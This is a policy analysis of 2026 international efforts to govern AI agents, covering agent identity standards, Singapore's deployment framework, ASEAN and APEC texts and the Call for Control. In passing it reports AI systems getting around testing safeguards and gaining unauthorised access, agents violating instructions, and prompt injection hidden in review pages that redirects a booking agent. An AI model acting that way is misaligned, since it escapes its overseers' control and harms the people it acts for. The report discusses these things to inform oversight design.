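In the CCTV report, experts who support the initiative say that agents are multiplying quickly but run on separate platforms, with no common language and little basis for trust between them. They argue that a few large companies keep users and developers inside closed systems, and that open standards would let smaller firms compete. In a closed market, the guesthouse would have to maintain a different booking agent for every big travel platform or lose customers who use the platforms it left out.

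Ou Zhonghong, a computer scientist at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, also warns that a malicious agent that joins a network can pass false information and improper commands to other agents, which could affect factories, hospitals and banks. Shared identity checks when agents join would make this harder, but they would not stop prompt injection.

Yao et al. argue on behalf of developing countries that a few countries and companies hold most of the advantages in AI, including the power to set standards, while many others have to adopt rules they did not help write. They also say that rival standards make cross-border cooperation more expensive for smaller states. These supporters all work at Chinese universities or institutes, and the CCTV report quotes nobody who disagrees.

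Little detailed criticism of the initiative has appeared. Nair (2026) argues in *China Is Writing the Rules for Global AI Agent Interoperability* that China is setting the rules while the United States and the EU watch, though the article, published on the news site Forkast, appears to be machine-written. The worry behind this argument is reasonable, and Chinese commentary partly supports it, since CCTV expects the initiative to reshape global competition in AI.

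A company gains a commercial advantage if its design becomes the standard. Its products already work with the standard while competitors have to rewrite theirs, and it may own patents that they need to license. China also has its national series to offer. A country that brings a finished draft to a standards committee often shapes the result, because everyone else has to argue for changes.

Political influence would come mainly through the rules for identifying agents. If an international standard accepted only credentials from government-approved registries, each government could decide which domestic agents may do business abroad and could learn who is responsible for them. A standard that also accepted private registries would give governments less of this power, but might make fraudulent operators harder to trace. Engineers can describe both designs in neutral technical language, so a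 government that doesn't take part in the standards committee may not notice the choice until the standard is in use.

Shared standards can keep markets open, as supporters argue, but this does not resolve the concern about who writes them. Closed systems are also not the only alternative to the initiative, since companies already share protocols such as A2A and the Model Context Protocol. The initiative's commitment to open standards would mean more if the CAC specified which body should write them, on what terms companies could use any patents, and whether each country could run its own identity registry.

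The choice of standards body matters most. If WAICO wrote the standards with its present members, the United States would have no vote, and Google and most other leading American developers would have little reason to give up their own protocols. A guesthouse in Lisbon, for example, might then need a separate agent for each set of standards. The ITU would be slower, but both China and the United States are members.

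## Work at the United Nations on identifying agents

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) announced a new Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI in Geneva on 9 July 2026, eight days before China's regulator called for research on agent identifiers. The group will study how to establish an agent's identity and when to trust it. The ITU said it started the work because agents may impersonate people or organisations and may take unauthorised actions across connected systems (ITU, 2026).

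An ITU focus group explores a subject and prepares material for later standards. Nothing it writes binds a government or a company.

### What the group may study

The ITU's terms of reference define an agent as "an autonomous software entity that interprets goals, formulates intent, and executes actions" for users, often by calling on tools or other agents. They use "agentic AI" and "AI agent" interchangeably and, unlike the OECD, do not distinguish between a single agent and a team of agents.

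The group covers digital identity for people and agents, and "trust management", which means deciding under what conditions a known agent may act. The drafters want systems to keep reviewing that decision based on the agent's behaviour.

The group's terms exclude agent protocols, AI governance and national digital ID. The makers of protocols such as A2A therefore still decide how agents exchange messages, and each state still decides how to identify its own citizens. The exclusion of AI governance presumably also prevents the group from addressing who pays when an agent causes a loss.

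Within those limits, the group is to produce use cases, designs for identity systems, frameworks for granting and withdrawing trust, and recommendations for future standards. An annex suggests more specific studies, including ones on the properties a record of delegation should have, agent payments (with Mastercard's and Visa's schemes as examples), and security gaps in open-source agents. Another would examine when a person should step in and how to arrange this without making large systems unworkable.

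According to the ITU, anyone from one of its 194 member states can join the group free of charge. The co-chairs are Debora Comparin of Thales, a French company that sells identity systems, and Amir Banifatemi. The Secure Identity Alliance, an industry association, supports the group. Its *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026) credits the group with 42 member states, 400 participants and 47 companies, but does not explain what each did to be counted.

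The French Interior Ministry was to host the first meeting at UNESCO in Paris on 30 November and 1 December 2026. The second is due in Geneva on 19 January 2027. The terms of reference give no date for the final report and refer instead to the ITU's general rules on how long focus groups last.

### One purchase in six steps

W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, which is working on the problem separately, says there is still no agreed way to verify an agent's identity, who controls it and what it is authorised to do before it acts. The basic parts of a solution are familiar from other kinds of digital identity. Suppose the traveller in Jakarta wants the agent to book and pay for one room in Lisbon.

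1. Issue a credential. The travel app's company gives the agent a signed digital file containing a public key, while the agent keeps a matching private key secret. The guesthouse's system sends the agent a random number, the agent signs it with the private key, and the system checks the signature against the public key. A program that had only copied the file could not produce that signature.
2. Tie it to a responsible person. Before issuing the credential, the company checks the traveller's identity and records who is responsible for the agent.
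3. Record the delegation and its limits. The traveller approves a second signed file that allows one room in Lisbon for four nights, at no more than 600 dollars in total, until Friday.
4. Check at the moment of action. The agent requests a room for 560 dollars. The guesthouse's system checks the signatures, the price and the expiry date, and whether anyone has withdrawn the credential. It would refuse a request for a 900-dollar suite.
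5. Log the action. Both sides keep a signed record of the order, the time and the delegation that the agent used.
6. Revoke the credential. If the traveller suspects that someone has hijacked the agent, the company withdraws the credential, and sellers that check it afterwards refuse the agent's orders.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A fake agent poses as the travel app's | A careless issuer gives credentials to anyone |
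| Tie to a person | Nobody can trace who ran the agent | Someone registers with stolen papers, or the traveller and the company dispute who is liable |
| Record the delegation | The parties disagree about what the traveller allowed | The traveller forgets to set a limit |
| Check | The agent spends too much or acts after Friday | The agent makes a bad purchase within its limits |
| Log | One side denies that the order took place | The log is abroad, where a court cannot get it quickly |
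| Revoke | A hijacked agent keeps buying | Earlier purchases stand, and some sellers rely on an old list of withdrawn credentials |

If a prompt injection on a review site steers the agent to a poor room at 590 dollars, the order still passes every check in step 4. The focus group's annex proposes comparing an agent's actions with its normal behaviour. That might catch a burst of purchases, but probably not one bad choice of room.

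The agent could also use the same delegation at three guesthouses, as in the earlier example where it held three rooms. Each guesthouse would see permission for one room and accept it. To prevent this, the guesthouses would need a shared record of used delegations. If the agent passes the job to another agent, the guesthouse also has to check the chain of delegations to make sure that no agent passed on more authority than it received.

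### Tracking people through their agents

A shared record would prevent the triple booking, but whoever kept it could also learn where the traveller was staying. The main privacy objection to agent identity is that a system for tracing agents can be used to track people.

Biometric Update's *UN panel on digital ID and AI coasts on assumptions* quotes a speaker who wants "a special ID that permanently links the AI to its owner" and a log of every use of the agent's key. This would make it much easier to hold owners responsible. But a person may use one agent to book travel, see a doctor and contact a lawyer. Companies could use the permanent ID to combine the records of all three, and a government could demand the whole log.

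Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS raised a related concern in *Thematic discussion 3*, a session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 7 July. Gregory warned that standards for recording the origin of images and video could become infrastructure for surveillance unless privacy is at their centre. The concern is at least as serious for agents, because much of what they do for people is private.

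Engineers have several technical replies:

- The agent can use a different identifier with each business. Only the issuer can connect them to the traveller, and it reveals the name when the law requires it.
- With selective disclosure, the agent proves only the fact that a seller needs. The guesthouse might learn that the delegation covers 560 dollars without seeing the traveller's full budget or passport number.
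- Sellers can download a list of withdrawn credentials and check it themselves. The issuer then does not learn about each purchase, although a list that is a day old will miss a credential withdrawn this morning.
- Single-use tokens could prevent the triple booking without a record of names. In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum designed digital cash that a bank could recognise as valid, or as already spent, without learning who had spent it. A later version revealed a person's identity only if that person spent the same coin twice.

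These methods reduce tracking but do not end it. The guesthouse will probably still ask for the traveller's name at check-in, and a card payment creates another record. An issuer that can link identifiers to a name is also a target for hackers, and a government could order it to reveal that link. The objection is therefore much stronger against permanent IDs and central logs than against agent identity in general.

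So far the ITU has not settled on a design. The focus group's terms of reference list privacy among the qualities to assess, but none of the studies suggested in the annex is specifically about it. One draft standard elsewhere in the ITU calls for "privacy-preserving disclosure" as well as auditability, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). Its drafters will have to decide how much an auditor may see.

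### From a focus group report to national use

The focus group must approve its reports by consensus, so a disagreement over privacy could delay them or leave them vague. The group then sends the reports to Study Group 17, the ITU's committee on security standards. A report leads to a standard only if the committee accepts a proposal for the standard and drafts it. Getting a proposal accepted is fairly easy, as the committee accepted 71 of 78 in June 2026, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026).

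Approval is harder. If a text has implications for policy or regulation, the committee first "determines" that the draft is ready. The ITU then consults its member states, and a later meeting can approve the text if no state opposes it. More technical texts take a faster route, in which the committee "consents" to a draft and the ITU invites final comments. At the June meeting, the committee approved ten texts by the slower route but not an eleventh, a guide to digital watermarking.

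The finished text is a "Recommendation", a voluntary standard that a government can make compulsory through national law or public contracts. If Portugal adopted the standard but Indonesia did not, the guesthouse might still be unable to check the traveller's agent. The Next Web (2026) points out that companies will keep setting de facto standards while the focus group works.

Study Group 17 started drafting before the focus group had met. By the end of its June meeting it had 25 items on agents under way, 17 of them new, and had approved none. The items include design guidelines for managing agent identity, a common format for identity data, and a report on security weaknesses in OpenClaw. A more general text on security requirements for AI systems had reached the "determined" stage, so the study group could approve it at its next full meeting in January 2027.

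This early start could save time, but it could also settle important choices before the focus group reports. The focus group is supposed to avoid subjects that a study group already covers, and the chairs of the two bodies will resolve overlaps case by case. Several identity drafts are already open, so the focus group may be able to cover less than its title suggests.

Study Group 17 also needs help from outside the ITU. It asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, to compare the two bodies' work and help develop a common approach to identity for people and agents. In July it invited the OpenID Foundation, whose standards let people use one account to sign in to many sites, to join the focus group, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026). If these organisations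 finish a different system before the ITU does and large companies adopt it, governments may have little reason to require the ITU's system.

### What states and scientists said about agents

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, just before the ITU's announcement. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not adopt binding rules.

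The Dialogue opened with a preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts who advise the UN. Rudaw quotes the report's finding that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and reports that the panel sees evidence of such cases accumulating. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, drew the Dialogue's attention to the panel's warning that several agents acting across connected systems can create new risks.

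An agent that violates instructions may also ignore the limits in its delegation. In the Lisbon purchase, the guesthouse's check would still block the booking of a 900-dollar suite, because the check works even if the agent disobeys. A seller that skipped the check would not have this protection.

Costa Rica made the most detailed statement on agent identity in the 7 July session on safe and trustworthy AI, which its representative co-chaired. She argued that when agents act for people or institutions across several platforms, governments' approaches must include "verifiable agent identity", "traceable delegation" and "effective revocation". She also asked for machine-readable permissions, secure data exchange and auditable actions. These requests cover nearly all of the six steps. They do not explicitly include the link to a responsible person, but she called more broadly for systems to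 connect "chains of responsibility".

The statement is a proposal by one state. Costa Rica's own list of work to advance before the next Dialogue in 2027 includes shared terminology, compatible incident reporting and evaluation in several languages, but not agent identity. The co-chair cited Estonia as an example of practical work. A project there is developing identity and registry frameworks for agents, along with legal recommendations and a public-sector trial, so that the state can deal with agents and hold someone accountable for them.

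Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the same session that oversight has to adapt as agents become more autonomous and work through more steps. Gill suggested linking national "sandboxes", in which developers test AI under a regulator's supervision, so that countries can share the results. Brazil and France spoke about AI in general. Brazil asked for people to keep final control over AI-supported decisions, and France asked for independent evaluation of models before release.

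The Dialogue's outcome is a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's benefits and risks, divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None of the four is specifically about agents. Costa Rica could raise its proposal again at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

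## What ASEAN and APEC members have agreed

ASEAN and APEC, which share seven members including Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam, have each agreed on texts about AI. The statement on AI that ASEAN's digital ministers adopted with Japan in January 2026 does not mention AI agents, and neither do the two texts in which APEC's leaders dealt with AI in November. The most practical advice on agents available to the region is a voluntary guide for companies from Singapore's government.

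### ASEAN's safety network and the promises made in Hanoi

ASEAN's leaders founded the ASEAN AI Safety Network with a declaration at their summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. In January 2026, ASEAN's digital ministers issued the Hanoi Digital Declaration, which covers digital cooperation more widely, and a separate statement on AI that Japan joined.

The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) lists 16 points under the words "we hereby commit to", but the verbs that follow are much weaker. The ministers commit to "explore potential engagement" with a group of states that supports the G7's work on AI, and to "recognise" the importance of cybersecurity. A government can meet the second commitment without taking any action. Six of the points begin with "cooperate", which requires some contact with others, though one meeting a year would probably be enough.

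The ministers come closest to a rule on agents in their first point, where they promise to expand the use of safe AI systems that rest on "meaningful human oversight, accountability and responsibility" throughout their life cycle. An agent is an AI system, so this promise covers the booking agent from Jakarta, even though it doesn't mention agents. China's initiative on agents, by contrast, has no point on human oversight.

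The ministers do not explain what makes oversight meaningful. A traveller who approves each payment oversees the agent, and so, in a sense, does an employee who reads a weekly report on bookings, but only the traveller can stop a bad purchase before it happens. The ministers commit to spreading systems that have oversight, but not to keeping other systems off the market.

In point 6, the ministers commit to working more closely with ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance on tests, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, including through the ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets evaluators compare systems. A regional benchmark could reveal failures that tests in English miss. For example, an agent that handles booking conditions well in English may misread the same conditions in Thai or Vietnamese. The statement does not require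 companies to submit their agents for testing or governments to act on poor results.

The statement mentions ASEAN's safety network twice, as one of several channels for cooperation on AI safety and as the home of a partnership programme focused on capacity building, which usually means training officials and engineers. Such training is useful because a regulator cannot question a company's safety tests if nobody on its staff understands them. But the statement does not authorise the network to inspect a company or order it to shut down an agent.

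The statement also uses "interoperability" in a regulatory sense, whereas the sense that matters for agents is technical. In point 3, the ministers want the AI governance frameworks of ASEAN and Japan to be interoperable, so that a company that follows one set of rules has less to do to satisfy the other. This would make compliance easier for a travel app that operates in both Jakarta and Tokyo, but it would not help the app's agent exchange messages with a hotel's agent.

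### AI at the Cebu summit

ASEAN's leaders met again in Cebu in the Philippines on 8 May 2026. In the resulting chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026), the member states write as "we" throughout, so it records more than the chair's own view. Only one paragraph of the year's key deliverables mentions AI, as a tool that small businesses and health services should use responsibly. The deliverables do not mention AI agents.

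In Cebu the leaders also "looked forward to" adopting a declaration on growth in small firms through AI. This announced a future text and should not yet be counted as a commitment. The subject is relevant to agents because small firms may buy them. A family guesthouse, for example, might buy a booking agent, and its owners would then need to know who pays if the agent confirms a room that does not exist. The leaders could use the declaration to ask suppliers to make that clear in their contracts.

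Elsewhere in the Cebu statement, the leaders stress the need for "clear, time-bound, and measurable actions" to carry out ASEAN's plans for 2045, with a mid-term review and progress reports. The January statement on AI has no dates, measures or reviews, so it falls well short of the standard the leaders set for ASEAN's long-term plans four months later.

### Singapore's guide for companies that deploy agents

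Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, a week after the ministers met in Hanoi. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for digital industries, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents they have built or bought. The framework is voluntary, but Singapore's existing laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

The framework has four parts:

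- Limit the agent in advance. The organisation first works out how much harm the agent could do. This depends on which actions it can take, whether anyone can reverse them and how much it decides for itself. The organisation then chooses a suitable task and restricts the agent's tools and data. It also gives the agent an identity and access controls, so that people can trace what it did.
- Make people responsible. The organisation divides responsibilities among its own staff and its suppliers, and decides at which points a person must approve an action, above all when the action is irreversible or the stakes are high. People tend to trust a system that has worked well so far, a habit known as automation bias. The framework therefore asks organisations to audit whether their human oversight still works.
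- Add technical checks. Before release, the organisation tests whether the agent completes its tasks, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly. It then releases the agent gradually and keeps monitoring it, because no test can anticipate everything.
- Prepare the users. People should know what the agent can do, what data it can see and what they themselves are responsible for. Employees who work with agents also need training, and enough practice in the underlying work to notice when an agent gets it wrong.

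The framework calls for companies to reserve human attention for the decisions where it matters, because nobody can watch every step of every agent once a company runs many of them. This is more realistic than a general demand for oversight, but it makes the choice of those decisions very important, and the framework leaves that choice to the company.

### One deployment, worked through

Suppose a company in Singapore runs the travel app that the traveller in Jakarta uses. It wants to release a booking agent and decides to follow the framework. The invented details below show what each part of the framework could involve.

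The company first sorts the agent's actions by how easily they can be undone. A flight search has no lasting effect, a room with free cancellation can be cancelled until the deadline, and a non-refundable ticket cannot be undone. The company lets the agent search freely but hold only one room at a time. For each trip, it issues a card number that stops working once the agent has spent the traveller's limit of 2,000 dollars. The agent may read the calendar but cannot change it or send email from the traveller's account. With these limits, the agent in the Lisbon example could not have reserved three guesthouses or run up 2,300 dollars in charges.

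Next, the company names a manager who is responsible for the agent's permissions and an engineer on each shift who can suspend the agent. The company's contract with the model's developer states how quickly each must tell the other about a fault. The company also requires the traveller to approve any non-refundable payment.

A traveller who sees fifteen approval requests for one trip will soon approve them without reading, so requiring approval for every action is less safe than it looks. The company could check its records for this. If most approvals arrive within two seconds, the checkpoint has stopped working, and the company should ask less often or show the important terms more clearly.

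For the technical checks, engineers build imitation hotels and airlines. In one test, the cheap flight sells out halfway through the booking. In another, a page of reviews contains hidden text telling the agent to choose a different hotel (a prompt injection). The engineers run each test many times because the same agent may behave differently each time. They examine the steps as well as the final booking, because an agent might book the right room after holding and abandoning two others.

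If the results are good enough, the company releases the agent to a few hundred customers and allows only refundable bookings for the first month. An alarm alerts the engineer on duty if an agent tries to hold a second room.

Before the first trip, the app tells the traveller in plain Indonesian that the agent can spend money and read the calendar, that the traveller must check the dates, and that they can call a person if something goes wrong. The company trains its support staff to read the agent's logs so that they do not have to rely on the agent's account of what happened.

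All this would probably have prevented the late cancellations in Lisbon, but it has drawbacks. The agent can't hold two rooms while waiting for a flight to be confirmed, as a human travel agent might sensibly do. A competitor that skips the tests could release its product months earlier. The imitation hotels will not behave exactly like the guesthouse's own booking agent, so the tests may still miss problems that arise only between agents from different companies.

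The owners in Lisbon get little from the framework if something goes wrong. They don't use the travel app and have no contract with the company that runs it. A clear division of responsibility inside that company may help them find the right person to write to, but it doesn't entitle them to compensation. No outside body has to confirm that the company followed the framework's recommendations.

### Whether ASEAN has taken up Singapore's framework

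Singapore's framework is not an ASEAN commitment. The ministers in Hanoi could not have endorsed it, because Singapore had not yet published it. ASEAN is not known to have adopted it since, and it is unclear whether the working group has formally discussed it. For AI safety, ASEAN and Japan rely instead on ASEAN's voluntary 2024 guide, its later extension to generative AI, and several international texts.

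Singapore's framework for AI agents could still become a regional text. There is a precedent, since ASEAN's 2024 guide closely follows an earlier Singaporean framework for AI in general. Singapore also leads joint tests of agents with other countries, which gives it practical experience to offer. Adoption by ASEAN would make the advice more widely known, but companies in the region would be free to ignore it if ASEAN kept it voluntary, as it is in Singapore now.

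### The text APEC leaders adopted in Shenzhen

APEC's leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, with China as chair. APEC calls its members "economies" because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part alongside states. All 21 economies sent a leader or a representative, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性* (2026), and Xi Jinping and the US president, Donald Trump, attended. On the second day, the leaders adopted a joint text called the Shenzhen Outlook.

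The Outlook is mainly about trade, transport links and economic growth. In the innovation section of the English text, AI appears only in the title of an earlier document, the APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030 (APEC, 2026). Otherwise the leaders write about "digital and emerging technologies", which also covers cloud computing and robots.

Two sentences concern safety. In the first, the leaders encourage governments to deal with digital risks such as data breaches, online scams and the malicious use of new technology. This would cover a criminal who uses an agent to defraud guesthouses. It fits less well when an agent causes a loss that nobody intended, as happened in Lisbon. The examples are not a complete list, but a government that dealt only with fraud would have done what the leaders encouraged.

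In the second sentence, the leaders say they "will support" people-centred innovation, "responsible approaches" and wider use of new technology throughout the economy. They do not define "responsible approaches". Since the same sentence promotes adoption, a government could cite it in support of either a testing requirement or a subsidy for companies that buy AI.

American and Malaysian lawyers might read the verb "will" differently, but APEC's leaders reaffirm near the start of the Outlook that "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" guide the forum. This works much like a disclaimer, so it would be hard to argue that anything later in the text creates a legal duty.

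The Chinese version differs from the English on one point. In APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), as released by the state news agency Xinhua, the sentence on risks refers to deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" (人工智能和其他新兴技术). The Chinese text thus makes explicit that the leaders see AI as a possible tool for malicious activity, which readers of the English have to infer. Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, summarised the sentence in words that match the English. The difference may come from an earlier draft or from a translator's choice. Elsewhere, the Chinese text mentions AI only in the titles of the AI Initiative and of a ministers' meeting, and it does not use the Chinese word for AI agents, 智能体.

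Although China hosted the summit, the Outlook gives no support to its July initiative on agents.

### What China proposed and what the leaders kept

The leaders also adopted a separate statement on technology and jobs, which probably originated as a Chinese proposal for a statement on AI.

EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) draws on APEC's account of talks between senior officials on 16 November to describe China's proposal. In it, China encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy, and called for safe and trusted AI development and action on digital divides (unequal access to technology).

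The adopted text, a statement on "Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity", appeared four days later. In it, APEC (2026) still encourages the use of technology in health care, education and energy and promises to improve digital access for all, but no longer calls for safe and trusted AI. The statement mentions AI only in the title of the AI Initiative, and the only safety it mentions is workplace safety. Its clearest promise on protecting people is that the leaders "will protect the rights of workers".

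This comparison relies on a summary of the proposal, which may have simplified it, and the adopted text could also combine several drafts. But summarising alone cannot explain the loss of both the subject, AI, and the words "safe and trusted".

APEC had used plainer language before. Its leaders adopted the AI Initiative in 2025, with "secure, accessible and reliable" AI among its priorities, according to EconoTimes. In July 2026 the member economies backed secure AI development and responsible adoption. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, still said that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI and were focused on deploying it safely, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The leaders published much less about AI than his briefing suggested.

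No public account identifies who asked for the change. The United States is an obvious candidate because it refused to endorse the Paris summit statement in 2025, but it accepted the AI Initiative the same year. Other members may have disliked particular wording or worried about endorsing a Chinese agenda.

The title of the main document changed as well. China had wanted a Shenzhen "declaration" with tangible results on AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). Xinhua at first reported that the leaders had unanimously adopted a declaration, but the published text was called an "Outlook", and officials did not explain the change. Lianhe Zaobao cites a Nikkei report that APEC's website briefly listed the Outlook among past leaders' declarations and then removed it. The change has no legal effect, because an APEC declaration would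 not have been binding either, but it may show that some members wanted the text to carry less weight than earlier years' declarations.

### How consensus shapes the wording

ASEAN and APEC adopt texts like these when no member objects any longer, without a vote, so each member can hold out until a sentence changes. Drafters usually save a disputed sentence by making it less specific. If one government will not accept "AI safety", for example, they can try "responsible approaches", which that government may interpret in its own way.

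Members of each body then decide for themselves whether to carry out what they agreed. This makes agreeing easier, but governments still ask for qualifiers that weaken their promises, seemingly because they worry about how others might use the words against them. APEC's statement on jobs, for example, has six paragraphs and contains "where appropriate" twice and "as appropriate" once.

The table assesses the strongest relevant clause from each body against the six questions. ASEAN's is the point on testing, which at least names a partner and a programme, and APEC's is the promise to support responsible approaches.

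| Question | ASEAN–Japan statement: testing | APEC Outlook: responsible approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The digital ministers of ASEAN and Japan | The leaders of the 21 economies |
| How strong is the verb? | "Commit to", weakened by "deepen" | "Will support", in a non-binding forum |
| What must they do? | Work more closely on tests, benchmarks and evaluation methods | Support approaches that the text does not describe |
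| To which systems? | AI, without a definition | Digital and emerging technologies, without a definition |
| By when? | No date | No date |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody |

The ASEAN clause is better than APEC's because outsiders could eventually check whether a regional benchmark exists, while they could not show that an APEC leader had failed to support a responsible approach.

Members that decide by consensus can still agree to a clause for checking whether commitments are carried out. APEC's statement on jobs makes the working group on human resources responsible for follow-up and requires senior officials to include the results in a yearly report. Members would be reporting on themselves, which is weaker than independent review, but a specific group has the task and readers know where to find the results. The same 21 economies could add a similar paragraph to a text on agents.

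### Why a forum with both the United States and China matters

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, but few of the bodies that write about AI include both governments. China is outside the G7, and the United States has not joined the new AI organisation in Shanghai. APEC includes both, and its members produce more than 60% of the world's economic output, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Delegates Press for Summit Statement Amid U.S.-China Trade Strains* (2026). The ITU also includes both, but its study groups work through technical experts, while APEC submits a text to the two presidents.

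AI products in the region already mix technology from both sides. *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (闫, 2026) describes a chatbot for learners on a platform that a Jakarta foundation runs with support from Google's charitable arm. The chatbot uses SEA-LION, a family of language models that AI Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages. Its flagship model builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a product like this became an agent and made a serious mistake, investigators might need information from companies in several APEC economies. With a shared way of reporting incidents, they would not have to arrange each request separately.

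The Shenzhen texts do not provide one. If the traveller in Jakarta had booked a room in Lima instead of Lisbon, both they and the guesthouse would be in APEC economies, but the guesthouse's owners would be no better off. The Outlook promises continued cooperation on trust in digital transactions and on cross-border data flows, but it does not mention the logs the owners would need to prove their case.

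At the APEC summit in November 2026, the United States, China and the 19 other members accepted only limited wording on AI. They agreed that governments should deal with scams and deliberate misuse. That is a narrow basis for rules on agents, though it could support some practical work, such as warning one another when criminals hijack agents to make fraudulent payments.

Vietnam will host APEC in 2027. It hosted the January meeting at which ASEAN and Japan agreed on meaningful human oversight, and it has signed the agreement to set up the Shanghai organisation, so its officials know both sets of texts. Eight of APEC's 21 members (Japan and seven ASEAN countries, including Vietnam) already accept the oversight wording, so Vietnam could propose it there with their support. The other 13 would still have to agree.

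## Human control, shutdown and incident alerts: the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Two statements from the autumn of 2026 address what should happen when people need to stop an AI system, a question the ASEAN and APEC texts do not cover. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call for Control). In November a group of governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris, known as the Paris Declaration or the Paris Call. It is separate from the statement of the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

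Both texts are about frontier models and neither mentions AI agents by name, but they matter for agents because the model determines each step an agent takes. The traveller's booking agent cannot continue without the model's next response. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can halt that agent, and every other agent built on the same model, by blocking the model's responses. No airline, guesthouse or travel app can stop so many agents at once.

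Tests of a model's autonomy, such as METR's, are also largely tests of agents.

The focus on frontier models leaves gaps. Neither text covers the choices of the company that runs the travel app, which sets the agent's spending limit and decides whether it may read the calendar. If the company built its agent on an older, smaller model, the agent would fall outside both texts and could still cost the guesthouse owners in Lisbon two nights' income.

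### What the leaders asked for in September

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders write that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A chatbot that only produces text could not break into anything, so the leaders are describing models that act as agents.

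They then state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". "Must" is a strong verb, but its subject here is AI, which cannot owe anyone a duty. The sentence does not name a government or company that has to keep AI under control. The leaders become more specific in three requests:

- They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
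- They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

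The request on access is the most useful for agents. An evaluator who can only use the finished product will mostly see behaviour that the developer has refined. To find out what a model would do if given a credit card and ten hours to work, the evaluator may need a version without some of its safeguards, realistic tools, complete logs and several weeks. The leaders do not define "sufficient access", so a company could claim that two days with the public product meets the request.

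*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, summarised the statement as a call for "binding safety measures". The statement does not use the word "binding". Its closest term is "mandatory", which describes the testing that companies should write into their own protocols. A company could meet that request by making such tests compulsory for its own staff, without any new law. The leaders did not ask for legislation, although common standards could lead to it later.

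The proposed institution would also need a good deal of work before it could operate. If one threshold were a model's ability to copy itself to another server and keep running there without help, somebody would have to define "without help", test every new frontier model and report the results, perhaps against the developer's wishes. The leaders leave all of this to the exploration.

None of the three requests has a deadline, and nobody is assigned to check the responses. The leaders address some of the governments that signed, but the text only "calls for" action, so a signatory that never shared an incident report would have ignored its own recommendation without breaking a commitment. Under the definition used here, the Call for Control is a joint political statement by many states and not yet a multilateral commitment.

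### Twenty countries, then twenty-one

The launch list of 21 September has 22 names. Two are Finnish, because both the president, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, signed. Another is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The other 19 come from one country each, which gives 20 countries plus the Commission:

- In Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.
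- Elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The accompanying press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives a total of 22 leaders from 20 countries. Any report of 22 countries is probably based on a count of the leaders. The statement stayed open for endorsement, and the count had changed by the next day. The version that the Dutch government published on 22 September had 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

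The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, noted France's absence in a headline. The French government was pressing the UN Security Council to take up AI and security that same week, so its absence did not come from a lack of interest. Stanciuc also reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement of his own during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20. Neither government is on record as giving a reason for not signing.

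The statement began with text messages between heads of government. According to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wrote to Canada's Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes. That speed helps explain why the list of governments is long and the wording is cautious. Twenty governments can agree within days on what others should do, but a promise about their own laws would have had to go through ministries and, in many cases, parliaments.

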